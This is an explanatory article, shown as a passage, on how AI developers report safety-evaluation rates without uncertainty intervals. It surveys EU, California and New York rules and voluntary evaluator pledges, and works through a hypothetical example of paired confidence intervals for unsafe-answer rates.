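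| Measure and setting | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic's wording | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness, without Anthropic's consumer site | 86.2% | 97.9% | "substantially more" | 40 |
| Acknowledging other views, on claude.ai | 52.9% | 60.2% | "considerably more often" | 350 |
| Acknowledging other views, without the consumer site | 45.7% | 41.4% | "slightly less often" | 1,020 |

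The first change would be convincing on almost any test. The last would need a test about as large as Anthropic recommends to grant applicants. With 500 prompts, its interval would run from a fall of 10.4 points to a rise of 1.8, so the difference described as "slightly less often" might be due to chance alone.

### What laws and pledges require

The EU has the broadest binding rule. Article 55 of its AI Act applies to companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as carrying systemic risk. As Vishwarupe and colleagues quote it, the article requires these companies to evaluate their models against "standardised protocols" that reflect the state of the art. It doesn't mention confidence intervals, but if regulators and researchers agreed that a state-of-the-art evaluation includes one, a developer that left it out would find it harder to argue that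 it had complied.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to run scientifically rigorous evaluations and to allow for the limits of their tests by leaving a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code therefore treats uncertainty mainly as something developers must account for in their decisions. Detailed results go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Companies have to publish only a summary, and only when it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the regulator could see an uncertainty interval that customers never see.

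California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires more public disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an uncertainty interval, a sample size or a comparison with the previous model. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Inventing an improvement might violate this rule, but reporting an accurate rate without its margin of error probably would not.

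New York's legislature initially went further on record-keeping. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure. Those records would be enough to calculate an interval, but the bill didn't require developers to publish one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

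All of these laws also focus narrowly on disasters such as biological attacks, major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. They largely exclude most of the rates in a typical safety table, including those for self-harm, hateful content and over-refusal. Even if these laws had a strict rule on intervals, most of the table would stay the same.

Recent voluntary pledges have focused on who evaluates the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic has begun giving a team from the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. This access could improve uncertainty reporting more than another checklist would, because an evaluator can count the prompts,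 see which ones are related, and learn whether the developer ran comparisons it didn't report. But as Anthropic describes it, the pledge doesn't specify any statistics, so METR would have to choose to publish them.

The clearest official statements about intervals are only advice. NIST researchers have explained why performance on a fixed test and performance on similar questions need different intervals, but NIST does not regulate AI developers, so a company can ignore its statistical reports without penalty.

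### One row, printed two ways

A hypothetical example shows how much a reader gains from a fuller entry. A developer tests two versions of a model on the same 2,000 harmful requests, which its staff wrote separately so that they are roughly independent. In the usual style, the result looks like this:

| Test | Version 2 | Version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, safe answers | 98.7% | 98.0% |

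With the counts and intervals, the same row becomes:

| Test | Version 2, unsafe answers | Version 1, unsafe answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, consumer system prompt | 26 of 2,000: 1.3% (0.9% to 1.9%) | 40 of 2,000: 2.0% (1.5% to 2.7%) | −0.7 points (−1.3 to −0.1) |

A note under the table could read: "Parentheses show 95% intervals for sampling error on similar requests. Each version answered the same 2,000 requests once, and the same grader marked all the answers. Both versions failed on the same 14 requests, version 1 alone failed on another 26, and version 2 alone failed on another 12. We chose this comparison before running the test."

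The fuller row gives unsafe answers because changes in a small failure rate are easier to see than changes in a safety rate near 100%. Each version's interval uses the Wilson method, which suits rare failures. The interval for the change comes from the requests on which the versions disagreed:

- change: (12 − 26) / 2,000 = −0.7 percentage points
- standard error: √(12 + 26 − 14² / 2,000) / 2,000 ≈ 0.31 points
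- 95% interval: −0.7 ± 0.60, or −1.3 to −0.1 points

This interval can't be calculated from the two counts alone. If the versions had failed on entirely different requests, it would run from −1.5 to 0.1 points and include zero. If version 1 had also failed on every request that version 2 failed on, it would run from −1.1 to −0.3. Readers therefore need the note's sentence about shared failures to tell whether the change exceeds the noise.

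It also shows that version 2 gave unsafe answers to 12 requests that version 1 had handled safely, which a customer can't see from the net improvement. Some of these changes may be random, since the developer ran each request only once, but a company that relies on the model in one of those areas would want to know about them.

An honest summary would be that version 2 probably gives fewer unsafe answers, though the size of the reduction is uncertain. The developer could truthfully announce that unsafe answers fell by 35%, but the interval for that relative change runs from about 5% to 55%, so the fall might be trivial or more than half.

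Even the word "probably" depends on the last sentence of the note. Two equally safe versions would split 38 disagreements this unevenly about 3% of the time. That is reasonable evidence of a difference if the developer chose this single comparison beforehand. If the developer had picked this row from a table of twenty because it showed the biggest improvement, the same numbers would be unremarkable.

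If the test involved an agent, the developer would also need to name the software around the model. In its advice on outside evaluations, OpenAI gives the example of software that saves a model's progress and retries failed actions. This software may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler set-up.

### What the longer row costs

The fuller row has a dozen numbers, not counting the note, while the first version has two. A developer comparing four models across 16 policy areas and two system prompts could fill many pages this way, and the document's main readers may not want them. The obvious compromise is to print intervals for the headline rates and for every change mentioned in the summary, and to put the rest in a data file. The *Evaluation Cards* project already displays the same results differently for researchers and policymakers.

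The calculations take almost no work. Reporting failures by severity is harder, because someone has to define and check the levels, and each level contains only some of an already small number of failures. If one of version 2's 26 unsafe answers was severe, the 95% interval for severe failures would run from about 0.01% to 0.28%. That range is too wide to be much use for planning, but readers should still know that one severe failure occurred.

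False precision is a more serious problem. Some readers will take "0.9% to 1.9%" as the range of failure rates to expect in their own product, when it covers only sampling error on similar requests with the same grader and settings, so the note has to say what the interval covers. Rounding also helps, because the unrounded limits, 0.889% and 1.898%, would suggest that the failure rate is known more precisely than it is. Labeling the interval is still better than omitting it, because a bare 98.7% also suggests false precision and gives readers less warning.

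Publishing the counts would not reveal the test prompts, because nobody can reconstruct a harmful request from "26 of 2,000". A developer could also publish a file that lists an anonymous number for each request, a code for its group, and whether each version passed. Outsiders could then calculate paired and clustered intervals without seeing the prompts. Naming each group's subject in the file might show attackers where a model is weak, but tables of results by policy area already do that.

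For a few tests, publishing even the method could help someone cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving the dangerous details of these tests out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and printing a statement from that body. In the statement, the body could confirm the number of prompts and the interval. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons might need this arrangement.

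Reporting uncertainty can put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, which is the drawback developers are least likely to mention. A company that prints "1.3%, and possibly as high as 1.9%" invites journalists to quote the higher figure, while a rival that prints "98.7% safe" looks more certain on the same evidence. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others. A common rule from a regulator, a large customer or an agreement between developers would remove that disadvantage. It would only need to require the count and a labelled interval with each published safety rate, and an interval for the difference with each claimed improvement.
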